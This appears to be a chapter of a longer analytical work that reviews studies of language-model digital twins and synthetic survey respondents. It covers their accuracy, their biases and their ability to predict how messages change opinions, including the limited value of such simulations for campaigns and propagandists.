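The most thorough unfavourable test used public data and far more varied questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the people whose answers make up the Twin-2K-500 dataset to join 19 new studies between April and June 2025. The 1,784 who took part answered questions on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods, privacy and sharing news. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions, acting as each person's digital twin. The team registered 164 outcomes in advance, so it could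 not choose favourable or unfavourable ones afterwards.

Accuracy here is one minus the average difference between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If the twin answers 6 and the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, accuracy is 0.83.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with GPT-4.1 answering as itself | 0.734 | 0.080 |
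| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given the 500 answers were barely more accurate than twins given demographics alone, and the difference was small enough to be chance. The answers did help rank people, but the correlation was only 0.2, which is weak. The twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, so it was about as reliable as the average answer of ten real people.

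Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and found five:

- *Insufficient individuation.* The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to what GPT-4.1 answered with no persona than to what the person answered.
- *Stereotyping.* They were closer still to the answers of personas with only demographic details, as if most of the other 500 answers had gone to waste.
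- *Representation bias.* Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and religious habits.
- *Ideological bias.* Twins were more trusting of other people, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and more relaxed about hiring algorithms and targeted advertising.
- *Hyper-rationality.* Twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly and to avoid common errors of judgment.

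The fifth distortion is a problem for anyone testing propaganda, because simulated people who already know the facts are a poor stand-in for real people who don't.

These results look less bad next to those of a conventional statistical program. Peng and colleagues trained one on some participants' real answers to each new question, which the twins never saw, and used it to predict everyone else's. Even when the program learned from 650 people, its predictions had a correlation below 0.29 with the real answers. Much of what people answer is apparently hard to predict from the 500 questions. The twins ranked people about as well as the program did after learning from 180 participants, so they could replace a modest pilot study for that purpose. In predicting exact answers, they matched the program after it had learned from about 75.

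### Too alike within groups, too different between them

Flattening makes the members of a group seem more alike than they really are, while stereotyping makes the group seem more different from everyone else. Both can happen when each persona gives its single most likely answer. Suppose 60 per cent of young city-dwellers favour a measure and 40 per cent of older country people do. Every simulated young city-dweller then says yes and every simulated older country person says no. The gap grows from 20 points to 100, and disagreement within each group disappears. Randomness in the choice of tokens reduces both effects, but often not enough.

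In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports that in the Pew Research Center's September 2026 test, synthetic surveys using digital twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Smith also describes exaggerated group differences and near-unanimous answers, which stereotyping and flattening would produce. Pew has a stake in polls of real people, but no obvious reason to make the errors look worse for Republicans than for Democrats.

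Park and colleagues also found that simulated people's attitudes matched their overall political ideology more closely than real people's did. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.57 among demographic personas, and 0.38 among simulated people based on interviews and surveys. Simulated people are therefore less likely to hold a mixture of views, such as wanting both lower taxes and stricter gun laws. A campaign using the simulation to look for voters it might win over on one issue would find too few.

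Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, found in its 2026 Senate test that its synthetic voters understated the differences between groups, the opposite of the error Pew found. They got the direction of most differences right, with a correlation of 0.79 with a large survey of real voters. The method may explain the contrast with Pew. Verasight asked OpenAI's GPT-6-sol how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate, and counted a 60 per cent chance of voting Democratic as 0.6 of a Democratic vote. A group of such personas therefore came out as 60 per cent Democratic instead of unanimous. If that is the reason, the builder of a simulation could partly control whether it overstates or understates group differences.

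The Senate test is valuable mainly because nobody, human or machine, could have read the answers. Verasight drew 1,000 personas per state from a table of 21 million kinds of voter (Simulmatics had 480) and froze its forecasts five weeks before the election. It then compared them with polling averages from the same date:

| | Synthetic voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
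| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error is a root-mean-square, which gives large misses extra weight by squaring them before averaging. An error of 8.3 points in the margin between two candidates means an error of about 4 points in each one's share. Much of the difference from the polls comes from the common lean, and removing it leaves errors of 6.0 and 5.1 points. Verasight had calibrated its table to the 2024 election, and a simulation anchored to the last vote will probably be slow to reflect changes in voters' choices. Verasight's errors were largest among the young, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, the groups whose choices the last election reveals least about.

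The synthetic voters did slightly worse than the polls, which were also poor. The difference was one winner, and 14 races are too few to establish a gap that small. But the simulation needed results from a recent election and fresh data on party identification from real surveys before it could start. A country without honest elections would not have reliable results to use.

### When the persona makes things worse

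A simulation can look accurate because the model gives sensible answers with or without a persona. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, checked for this by asking every question twice, once with a description of a real American respondent to the World Values Survey and once without it. The descriptions used up to eight traits, such as age, job, religion and income. The comparison covered 31 questions and more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs.

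The personas did not clearly improve the match overall, and in many cases they significantly worsened it. The match barely changed on most questions, but it got worse on a few questions and for groups with few members. An analyst who looked only at the overall score would have missed this.

Taday Morocho and colleagues used two small open models, Llama-2-13B from 2023 and Qwen3-4B from 2025, and asked for each answer only once. Both models are far less capable than those of late 2026, so the result can't show that personas fail on GPT-6 or Claude. The study's lasting contribution is its comparison of answers with and without a persona. A seller who quotes a high accuracy figure without that comparison may be charging for 1,000 personas that all answer like the same person.

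### Why the results differ

Park's and Peng's teams reached nearly opposite conclusions about twins, though both used hours of data about each person. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, and its relevance probably matters more. Park's survey-based twins answered General Social Survey questions using the same person's answers to other questions from that survey, whereas Peng's twins had to predict opinions on luxury brands from personality tests and reasoning puzzles. Park and colleagues make the same point with the example of using an interview about fashion to predict views on fitness.

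Peng and colleagues point out that Park's original study got its high correlations by comparing answers across questions for each person, while theirs compares answers across people for each question. Nearly everybody agrees that theft is wrong, and few people think their taxes are too low. A twin that reproduced only these general tendencies would get a high correlation across questions, even if it couldn't distinguish the person it models from a neighbour.

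AI simulations match real polls more closely on familiar questions than on new ones. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, describes a twin system called THESEUS that came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 on which party people would back for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions it was off by as much as 12.8 points. The three work for Verasight and have the same interest in the outcome as before, but the pattern makes sense, because newspapers print Trump's approval rating every week and a model may only need to repeat it. To avoid this problem, Morris and Leff, in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, invited pollsters and market researchers to submit their own questions, then put them to 2,000 real adults and a matched synthetic sample. The synthetic answers failed to reproduce human patterns on both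 political and non-political questions.

Peng's team found the same effect in an experiment on people's tendency to stick with the default, the option already selected. The simulated twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous version of the experiment but not at all in a new one, probably because they were reproducing the published result.

Another cause is that some groups wrote little of the training text. If few rural Black conservatives have written on the web, a model has little to learn from except what other people have written about them. Personal data can partly make up for this. When Park and colleagues used demographic personas, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups. With interviews and surveys, the difference fell to 5.2 points, the same as the difference in how consistently those groups answered when asked again. The gap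 by education fell from 6.9 points to 2.7. But interviews alone slightly widened the gap by race, and the gap by religious attendance also grew. The groups for whom builders most need interviews may also be the least willing to give them, which matters for policy.

The last possible cause is the training that makes chatbots polite and helpful. In Peng's studies, the correlation between twin and person was lower on politics and wherever one answer was more socially acceptable than another. Twins leaned towards the acceptable answer, and even reported using Netflix and TikTok less than the people they were modelled on did. The writing that the model learned from and the company's standing instructions could also contribute. The problem is more that simulated people rarely hold embarrassing opinions, though the public holds many, than that they have a simple left-wing bias. Park's personas on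 Claude Opus 5.5 were at most 0.03 standard deviations too liberal, and Verasight's GPT-6 voters were too Republican.

### Do newer models do better?

Tests from 2025 still seem relevant because newer models have not reliably predicted people's opinions better, despite large improvements in mathematics and programming. Peng and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.23. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, did worse. In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns switched to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and added each person's voting record and an attitude question, but these changes did not reliably improve the results. Their later twin experiments found no benefit from newer models or from combining several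 models.

The 2024 version of Park's study, which used GPT-4o, reported that interview twins predicted people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as people reproduced their own answers when asked again. The same calculation with the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 gives 87 per cent. The team has since revised its analysis, so the comparison is rough, but two years of progress in AI have clearly not changed the score much.

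Opus 5.5 did worse than GPT-4o in some ways. Its demographic personas had only 70 per cent of the human spread of answers, while GPT-4o's had nearly all of it. But Opus 5.5 made better use of interviews, and with an interview and survey its spread rose to 87 per cent. A stronger model may give the typical answer more consistently when it has little information about a person, and depart from it more appropriately when it has a lot.

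Park and colleagues' other runs show the separate effects of capability, data and training most clearly. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, matched 69.0 per cent of people's answers when it had their interviews and surveys. Opus 5.5 matched 72.8 per cent with the same information, about 4 points more. Giving Opus 5.5 the interviews and surveys instead of demographics raised its score by 12 points. Fine-tuning Qwen on other participants' interviews and answers raised its score to 75.2 per cent, above Opus. YN-mini's lead over GPT-6 Astra on Chinese household questions also suggests that training can matter more than capability.

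A government or company with good records and a modest model could therefore simulate a population more faithfully than one with the best chatbot and a census table. Further progress will probably depend on who collects the data, and general improvements in models may do little without it. However, Qwen was trained on people's answers to the same questions that were on the test, and nobody can collect such answers for a question that has yet to come up.

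A user who tracks public opinion with a commercial model can mistake a model update for a change in people's views. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer as different personas. According to Verasight's account of the study, the same prompt gave different results over three months.

### What each level of fidelity is good for

Personas do not need to match real people closely to help find possible objections to a draft. A persona only has to raise a point that real people might also raise, and an officer can then judge it on its merits. Demographic personas are probably adequate for this, although they will miss some objections because they are polite and ideologically consistent.

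Estimating percentages requires more accuracy. Simulations have come within 2 points, which is as accurate as an ordinary poll, but mainly on questions that pollsters already ask. On new questions, where a simulation would save the most money, errors have been as large as 12.8 points. Errors of that size still allow a user to distinguish a measure with 80 per cent support from one with 40 per cent, but they are far too large to predict the result of a referendum that stands at 52 to 48. Users also can't tell in advance whether the error on a new question will be small or large.

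To estimate how many people hold extreme views, a simulation needs the right spread of opinion as well as the right average. Suppose that attitudes to a measure follow a bell curve, and that the most hostile 2.3 per cent of people would defy it openly. In a city of a million adults, that is about 23,000 people. A simulation with the correct average but only 70 per cent of the real spread, as with Park's demographic personas, would give about 2,100, so an official relying on it would plan for about a tenth of the real opposition. With 87 per cent of the spread, as with simulations based on interviews and surveys, the estimate would be about 10,700.

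A weak correlation can still be useful for sorting individuals if the user doesn't mind mistakes. Suppose a party wants to divide voters into a more and a less sympathetic half. Sorting them at random would put 50 in 100 people in the correct half. If attitudes are normally distributed, twins with Peng's correlation of 0.2 would get about 56 right, which might be enough to justify using them for a million cheap letters. On questions with ordered answers, Park's best twins had a correlation of 0.64, enough to get about 72 right. That would still put 28 people in 100 in the wrong half, so neither kind of twin is a sound basis for decisions about a particular person.

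## Do simulated people change as real people do?

A pretest depends on response fidelity, and a simulation can describe current opinion well without having it, as in the vaccination example. Some simple algebra shows why. Suppose the real average answer is *C* in a group that sees nothing and *T* in a group that sees the message, and the simulation is off by *e*₀ in the first group and *e*₁ in the second. The simulated treatment effect is then

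(*T* + *e*₁) − (*C* + *e*₀) = (*T* − *C*) + (*e*₁ − *e*₀)

where *T* − *C* is the real effect. If the simulation overstates support by 10 points in both groups, the errors cancel and the effect comes out right. If it is 1 point too low in the first group and 2 points too high in the second, a pollster would be very happy with it, but a real effect of 2 points would appear as 5.

In *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, Li and Ji (2026) compared how accurately models simulate people's beliefs with how accurately they simulate changes in those beliefs. They used an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries, in which each participant received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Li and Ji gave three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) a description of each participant and the text they had seen, and asked for the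 participant's answers. Averaged over the countries, the simulated level of belief in climate change was within 0.7 points of the real level on a 100-point scale. But GPT-4o-mini's estimates of how much an intervention changed that belief were off by 12.5 points on average.

Some of this error comes from noise in the human data. Dividing 59,508 people among 62 countries and 12 conditions leaves about 80 in each group, so the real effect in any one country is uncertain by several points. But noise can't explain all of the error, because across all outcomes the language models' estimates of effects were off by 8.8 to 9.5 points, while ordinary regression was off by 4.3. The regression had the advantage of being fitted to other participants' responses to each intervention.

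Accurate descriptions of a country's opinions were also a poor guide to whether the estimated effects there would be accurate. Only Saudi Arabia and Venezuela were among both the ten countries whose opinions GPT-4o-mini described best and the ten whose responses it estimated best.

### Direction, ranking, size and who is moved

People who say that a simulation predicts the effect of a message may mean any of four things:

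- *Direction:* whether the message moves people towards the sender's aim or away from it.
- *Ranking:* which of several messages works best, which second best, and so on.
- *Size:* how far the message moves people.
- *Who is moved:* which groups respond and which don't.

A simulation can succeed at one and fail at the others. This table gives invented figures for three messages in favour of a new tram line.

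| Message | Real effect on support | Simulated effect on support |
|---|---|---|
| A | up 3 points | up 9 points |
| B | up 1 point | up 5 points |
| C | down 1 point | up 1 point |

The simulation ranks the messages perfectly, and the correlation between its effects and the real ones is 1, but it triples the effect of A and fails to show that C backfires. It could also be wrong about who is moved. If message A moves people under 40 by 6 points and older people not at all, a simulation that shows 9 points in both groups will lead the campaign to spend half its money on people who don't respond.

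Someone choosing a slogan only needs to know how the messages rank. A health service deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost needs to know how large the effect is, and anyone who plans to send different messages to different people needs to know who each message affects.

### The archive of 70 experiments

The best evidence for correct rankings comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024). Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, so they could not report only the comparisons that worked. Hewitt and colleagues then had GPT-4 play hypothetical Americans in each experiment, using the original texts and survey questions. The predicted effect was the difference between the groups'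 average answers.

Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results and were at least as accurate as human forecasts. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, the version that *Nature* published in 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It again reports a strong correlation, similar to that of pooled human forecasts, and finds that prominent open models also do well. According to Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the results, combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

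A correlation across many experiments can make a simulation look more accurate than it is. Suppose one experiment tests two messages with real effects of 10 and 11 points, another tests two with effects of 1 and 2, and the simulation swaps the two values within each pair. The correlation across all four messages is still 0.98, because the simulation correctly predicts which experiment has the larger effects. But anyone using it to choose the more effective message in each experiment would choose the wrong one both times.

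Megastudies are closer to what a campaign does, because each one tests many treatments for the same goal on one large pool of people. The *Nature* version includes 15 of them, with 606 effects. GPT-4's predictions had lower correlations with the measured effects in these studies, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. A campaign that can't afford a panel of experts could therefore get advice of about the same quality from GPT-4, a model released in 2023.

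The sizes were much less accurate. Bickley puts GPT-4's estimates at about twice the real effects. Halving every estimate would leave the ranking unchanged, but a user who didn't know to do this could plan too small a trial. A trial needs roughly 2,500 people in each group to detect a 4-point rise in a yes-or-no answer, and about 10,000 to detect a 2-point rise. A research team that trusted a simulated rise of 4 points when the real rise was 2 would recruit a quarter of the people it needed and would probably miss the effect.

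The factor varies between simulations, so no single correction fits them all. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, simulations on Claude Opus 5.5, a far newer model, exaggerated by much more than a factor of two.

Ashokkumar and her colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could help someone do harm. They asked it to predict how social media posts would affect people's intention to get a Covid vaccine, and checked whether it could pick out the posts most likely to lower that intention. Bickley concludes that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages could still help a user choose the most damaging ones from an existing set.

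### Had the model already read the results?

Language models are trained on research papers and news stories about them, so GPT-4 might have been repeating some of the published results it seemed to predict. This problem, called leakage, probably affected the twins that Peng and colleagues tested on the famous experiment about defaults.

Hewitt and colleagues answered the objection by separately analyzing studies that were still unpublished at GPT-4's training cutoff. The correlation for these was 0.90, slightly higher than for the whole archive, and it remained high in the *Nature* version. Because these results weren't in the training data, simple recall doesn't account for GPT-4's success.

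The reply does not answer a weaker form of the objection, which is that an unpublished experiment usually resembles published ones. If twenty papers report that people support a policy more when they hear that experts favour it, the model can use them to predict the result of the twenty-first. Human experts make forecasts in much the same way, and a simulation should contain this kind of knowledge if an advertiser is using it to test an ordinary message. The knowledge helps much less in new settings. Jacy Anthis, a researcher who is otherwise optimistic about the method, said in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* that simulated subjects generalise poorly to such settings.

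Later models need new tests for the same reason. Data used to train models since 2024 may include the working paper and results that were still unpublished when GPT-4 predicted them, so a high score for GPT-6 on the same 70 experiments would prove little.

Leakage can make a simulation look better than it is, but it can't explain why a simulation fails, so it doesn't weaken Li and Ji's unfavourable results.

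### Later tests of direction and size

In tests since 2024, simulations have predicted the direction of change better than its size. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, compared people with simulated participants in three foreign-policy experiments, some with individuals and some with groups. The simulated participants changed in the same direction as the people in all three, but how closely they matched depended on the task and on how the group received its advice. The human results dated from 2022, so leakage into the models' training data could have improved the match. Zhu and colleagues make the modest recommendation, which their evidence supports, that simulations be used to find treatments worth testing on real groups.

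In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) turned every human observation in a well-known survey experiment about perceptions of accuracy into a prompt, and ran the same statistical analysis on the human and simulated answers. Several simulated effects went in the same direction as in the human data, but their sizes and the kinds of people who responded most varied between models, which a user with only one model could not notice.

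Field experiments are a harder test than survey experiments because people face real choices, often without knowing that anyone is studying them. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) used language models to forecast the results of 276 field experiments and got about 78 per cent right. That figure needs a baseline too, since always guessing that the intervention worked might score nearly as well. The forecasts were also less accurate on complex social issues, which include many of the subjects governments and propagandists care about.

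### From opinions to actions

People often agree with a message and then do nothing about it. In the climate experiment that Li and Ji used, participants could do a task that got up to eight trees planted. The correlation between believing in climate change and doing the task was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini.

To improve the simulation, Li and Ji then had the model first reason about each person's values, beliefs and sense of duty. This cut the error in the estimated effects on belief from 12.5 points to 3.9, but the error for tree-planting rose slightly, from 8.4 points to 8.7. The reasoning also raised the correlation between belief and action to 0.75, making the simulated people more consistent than real ones. Showing the models examples of real participants' answers sometimes made the estimates far worse. Claude 3 Haiku's error for tree-planting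 rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

A likely reason, according to Li and Ji, is that people who write about their actions usually give reasons for them. A model's training data therefore contain many cases in which belief and behaviour agree, and fewer in which someone means to act but never does. Li and Ji did not look inside the models to confirm this. When they told GPT-4o-mini that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes, its estimate improved for one message, stayed about the same for another, and fell too low for a third.

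The size of the error also depended on the kind of appeal. GPT-4o-mini overstated the effect on belief by 3.3 points for messages about what other people do and value, by 8.1 for arguments and evidence, and by 10.1 for exercises in imagination or feeling, such as writing a letter to a future generation. When the researchers rewrote a message about scientific agreement to remove its persuasive force, the estimated effect fell substantially, so the model was responding to the argument in the text. An exercise in imagination works through the reader's feelings, which aren't in the text. Much propaganda appeals to fear or pride, and simulations may be least accurate about those appeals.

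In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) first tested ways of encouraging greener behaviour, particularly using less disposable plastic, on 15,000 invented personas. They then tried the methods selected from this pretest on about 1,200 American adults. Some read a fixed statement, some talked with a standard chatbot, and some talked with one that adapted to them. The researchers repeated the trial on 1,200 simulated copies of these participants and on 1,200 invented personas.

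Both simulated groups shifted significantly, while the real people barely moved. The copies based on real participants came closer to the human pattern than the invented personas did, but they still overstated the effects. This is more serious than an error of scale, because the simulated results make several methods look effective. If none of them moves people much, there is little real difference between them to rank.

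### Whether simulations show who is moved

Targeting depends on what statisticians call interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, a message might persuade young people but annoy their parents. Interactions are harder to predict than average effects, even for experts, and simulations do noticeably worse on them. According to *The AI interviewer*, a team led by Cui used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions.

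In the *Nature* study, GPT-4's predictions were broadly accurate within each demographic group, and somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. This is encouraging, but it doesn't quite show that a simulation can identify which messages work on which groups. If ten messages had nearly the same effects on men as on women, a simulation could predict the results for both sexes very well without predicting how they differ. To show that it can find a message that works only on women, researchers would have to score its predictions of the difference in each message's effect between the sexes.

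Li and Ji's results suggest that the usual checks would compare the wrong groups. When they refined the prompts, the accuracy of simulated opinions improved unevenly by age and sex, but the main inequalities in the accuracy of estimated effects were by political orientation and social status. A government might confirm that a simulation described the old as well as the young, yet not notice that it misjudged how conservatives or poor people would respond to a measure.

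### Conversations and groups

Most of these tests involve a single message. But AI chatbots can argue with a person for several turns, so a propagandist who wanted to train or choose a persuasive one would need simulated people who respond realistically to a whole conversation.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, recorded how real people's beliefs changed while GPT-5 tried to persuade them, asking for a rating after each of its messages. About half of the people hardly moved. The others shifted a lot early on and then drifted partly back. The researchers built three kinds of simulated target and compared them:

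- An ordinary persona played by a language model.
- The same kind of persona with a description of how its beliefs support one another.
- A program that stores the beliefs as probabilities. It splits each message into separate claims, raises or lowers the beliefs that each claim bears on, works out what follows for the main question, and only then has a language model (GPT-5.4-mini) write the reply.

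They exposed each target to GPT-5's arguments and to a crude persuader that only repeated one sentence, which said either that the proposition was true or that it was false. Both kinds of persona changed their beliefs more after repetition than after argument. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments changed an ordinary persona's belief by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, while repetition changed it by 0.89. The program with stored beliefs changed them less after repetition than after argument.

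The choice of simulated target can greatly change the result of a pretest. Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders, five of them advanced models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The sixth, the crude repeater, came second when the target was the ordinary persona, first when it was the persona with the extra description, and last when it was the program. Someone who used the personas to choose a persuader might have concluded that making arguments was a waste of effort.

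The persona with the extra description also favoured one side of some questions. Its score rose from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the vote, but stayed at 0.99 when GPT-5 argued the opposite. A campaign against felons' voting rights that tested its arguments on this persona would conclude that none of them work.

The program with stored beliefs looks like a real improvement, but the evidence is weaker than the rankings suggest. GPT-5.4 scored its conversations 81 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for those of real people and 65 for those of ordinary personas. But when the researchers checked how closely each target ended up to a real person with similar starting beliefs, the program's average error was 0.143, barely lower than the ordinary persona's 0.145. The real participants also never faced the crude repeater, so the experiment did not test the sensible assumption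 that mere repetition wouldn't persuade them.

Han, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Ψ-Bench*, judged simulated targets more favourably. They had one persuader model debate real people and versions of the same people simulated by DeepSeek-v3.2. On a nine-point scale of persuasive effect, the persuader averaged 4.94 with the real people and 4.77 with the simulated ones, and the scores for matched conversations had a correlation of about 0.45. However, only five people took part, in 50 conversations, and DeepSeek-v3.2 also scored the persuasive effect.

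Han and colleagues also tested their simulated people on real debates from a Reddit forum where people say whether an answer has changed their mind. They deleted the person's last reply, had the simulated version write it, and asked the judge how persuaded the writer seemed. Across pairs of debates where one changed somebody's mind and the other did not, the judge gave the first a higher score about 67% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and replies simulated without any description of the person gave about 61%. The personas therefore contain some information about who will change their mind, but not much. With the real replies, the judge was right 96% of the time, so the weakness lay mainly in the simulated replies.

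Simulated people are also too ready to agree with one another. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b, against an experiment with 341 people. The participants rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw how others had rated them, and could then revise their own ratings. The researchers gave the models each participant's demographic details and personality scores, then put the models through the same steps.

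The simulated people changed their ratings more than the humans did. For 11 of the 12 models, the changes also followed the opinions of others more closely. The correlation was about 0.32 for humans and averaged 0.47 for the six models that don't reason step by step. How much a simulated person changed was little help in predicting how much the real one would. The models were better at predicting whose opinions a participant would want to keep seeing.

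If simulated people conform slightly too much in each round of a multi-agent simulation, the error can compound until it dominates the result. For example, if real people close 10 per cent of the gap between themselves and their neighbours in each round, and simulated people close 20 per cent, then after ten rounds about 35 per cent of the original disagreement remains among the real people and 11 per cent among the simulated ones. These rates are invented, and real networks are more complicated. But a propagandist watching the simulation would conclude that a message spreads to nearly everyone, and an official would conclude that opposition to a measure dies down by itself.

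### Headlines and twenty years of news

Some simulations that researchers present as tests of vulnerability to propaganda don't measure change. In *Simulating Misinformation Vulnerabilities with Agent Personas*, Farr, Ng and colleagues (2025) wrote eight personas, including a soldier, a college student and a believer in conspiracy theories. They showed the personas 2,132 headlines and asked whether each was real. The normal news reader persona on GPT-4 came closest to human readers' judgments. The judgments depended little on a persona's profession but heavily on whether it believed in conspiracy theories.

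Farr and colleagues take this as support for using such personas in place of people. But the study didn't record what personas or people believed before and after reading a headline, so the comparison concerns opinion fidelity. Six of the eight GPT-4 personas were better than the human readers at spotting false headlines, much like Peng's hyper-rational twins. The study also can't show that the conspiracy persona resembles real believers, because it didn't separate conspiracy believers from the other human readers.

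In *Debiasing International Attitudes*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated changes in American views of China from 2005 to 2025. The team, mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, built about 2,000 American personas from survey records and posts on X, and collected more than 100,000 news articles about China. For each year, every persona chose articles by their headlines, read them, weighed them against its existing views and then rated China. The researchers compared the ratings with the Pew Research Center's polls.

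The personas became far more hostile to China than real Americans did, on both Qwen3-14B and GPT-4o. Sukiennik and colleagues tried three corrections. Rewriting the articles as neutral lists of facts helped only modestly. Adding a second agent that criticised each article before the persona read it worked best overall. The third, designed to expose the models' own leanings, had contradictory results on the Chinese and American models.

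The critic may have worked because real readers are sceptical of the news, as the researchers suggest. It may also have worked because it raised ratings that were too low, which any source of favourable comment would have done. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, because the researchers knew the right answer when they chose the corrections. A military planner simulating attitudes in 2027 won't have next year's polls to show which correction to use. To find out whether the critic makes personas more realistic in general, someone would have to fix the method first, then forecast attitudes that nobody has yet measured, preferably towards another country.

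### Correcting a simulation with real responses

Several teams now use people's responses to earlier experiments to improve simulations. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. In studies not used in training, the predictions of their best model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, were 36 per cent closer to the distribution of human answers. This is good evidence that the right data can help a fairly small model, but weaker evidence about treatment effects, because a model can come closer to the answers in both groups of an experiment and still misjudge the difference between them.

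*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a common strategy called validate-then-simulate, in which researchers show that a model reproduces some known experiments, then use its answers in place of people's in a related setting. How well this works depends on how closely related the settings are, and researchers disagree about what would count as adequate proof. If a model ranks vaccination messages well, that is relevant evidence for using it on another vaccination message, but it hasn't been tested on messages meant to demoralise soldiers.

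A safer method is to run a small human trial on the same question and use it to correct the simulation. Zhu and colleagues work with one such technique, prediction-powered inference. Suppose 100,000 personas show an effect of 6 points. The researchers recruit 1,000 real people and measure an effect of 2.5 points, then simulate those same people and get 6.5. The simulation was 4 points too high for these 1,000 people, so the researchers subtract 4 from the large simulated result and get an estimate of 2.

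The correction removes the systematic exaggeration, but how far it reduces the number of real participants needed depends on how well the simulation predicts individuals' answers. If the correlation between simulated and real answers within each group is *r*, the best version of the method needs about 1 − *r*² times as many real participants as an ordinary trial. That means 4 per cent fewer participants at the correlation of 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found for their twins, and would mean about 41 per cent fewer at the 0.64 of Park's best twins.

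## How much power does testing on simulated people add?

A campaign can test its messages without simulated people. It can poll voters on the issues they care about, listen to a focus group criticize a draft, or run several versions of an advertisement online and count the clicks. The most informative method is usually a survey experiment, in which a testing company shows each advertisement to a few hundred randomly chosen people, shows others something unrelated, and asks all of them how they will vote. Anyone who already uses these methods well has less to gain from simulation.

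Many campaigns already test their advertisements on real people. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues report in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024) that one company, Swayable, tested advertisements for Democrats in 20 of the 36 House races that forecasters called toss-ups in 2022, up from 6 of 30 in 2018. It did the same in every toss-up Senate race in 2020 and 2022, and it has competitors.

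### What a better choice of message is worth

A test helps a campaign pick a better message than it would otherwise have picked. The size of the improvement depends partly on two numbers already used to weigh Chaudhary and Penn's argument: *r*, the correlation between a test's scores and the messages' true effects, and *m*, the average highest value among as many draws from a standard bell curve as there are messages. Part of any high score is luck or error, so a message that scores *z* standard deviations above average is only *r* × *z* standard deviations above average in its true effect. For the top scorer, *z* is *m* on average. Multiplying by *s*, the standard deviation of the true effects in percentage points, gives the expected gain over a message picked at random:

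*r* × *s* × *m*

For ten messages, *m* is about 1.54. If *s* is 1 point, a poor simulator (*r* = 0.2) gains the campaign 0.31 points, and an excellent one (*r* = 0.8) gains it 1.23 points.

A survey of real people also has an *r* below 1, because of sampling error. If the standard error is *e*, then *r* is *s* / √(*s*² + *e*²). With an error of 2 points, *r* is about 0.45 and the gain is 0.69 points. Getting the error that low on a yes-or-no question takes roughly 625 people per message, or 6,250 for all ten. At the $2.50 per respondent that campaign practitioners quoted to Hewitt and colleagues, the survey costs about $15,600. Surveying four times as many people would halve the error and raise the gain to 1.09 points, for $62,500. A simulator needs an *r* of 0.45 to match the smaller survey and 0.71 to match the larger one.

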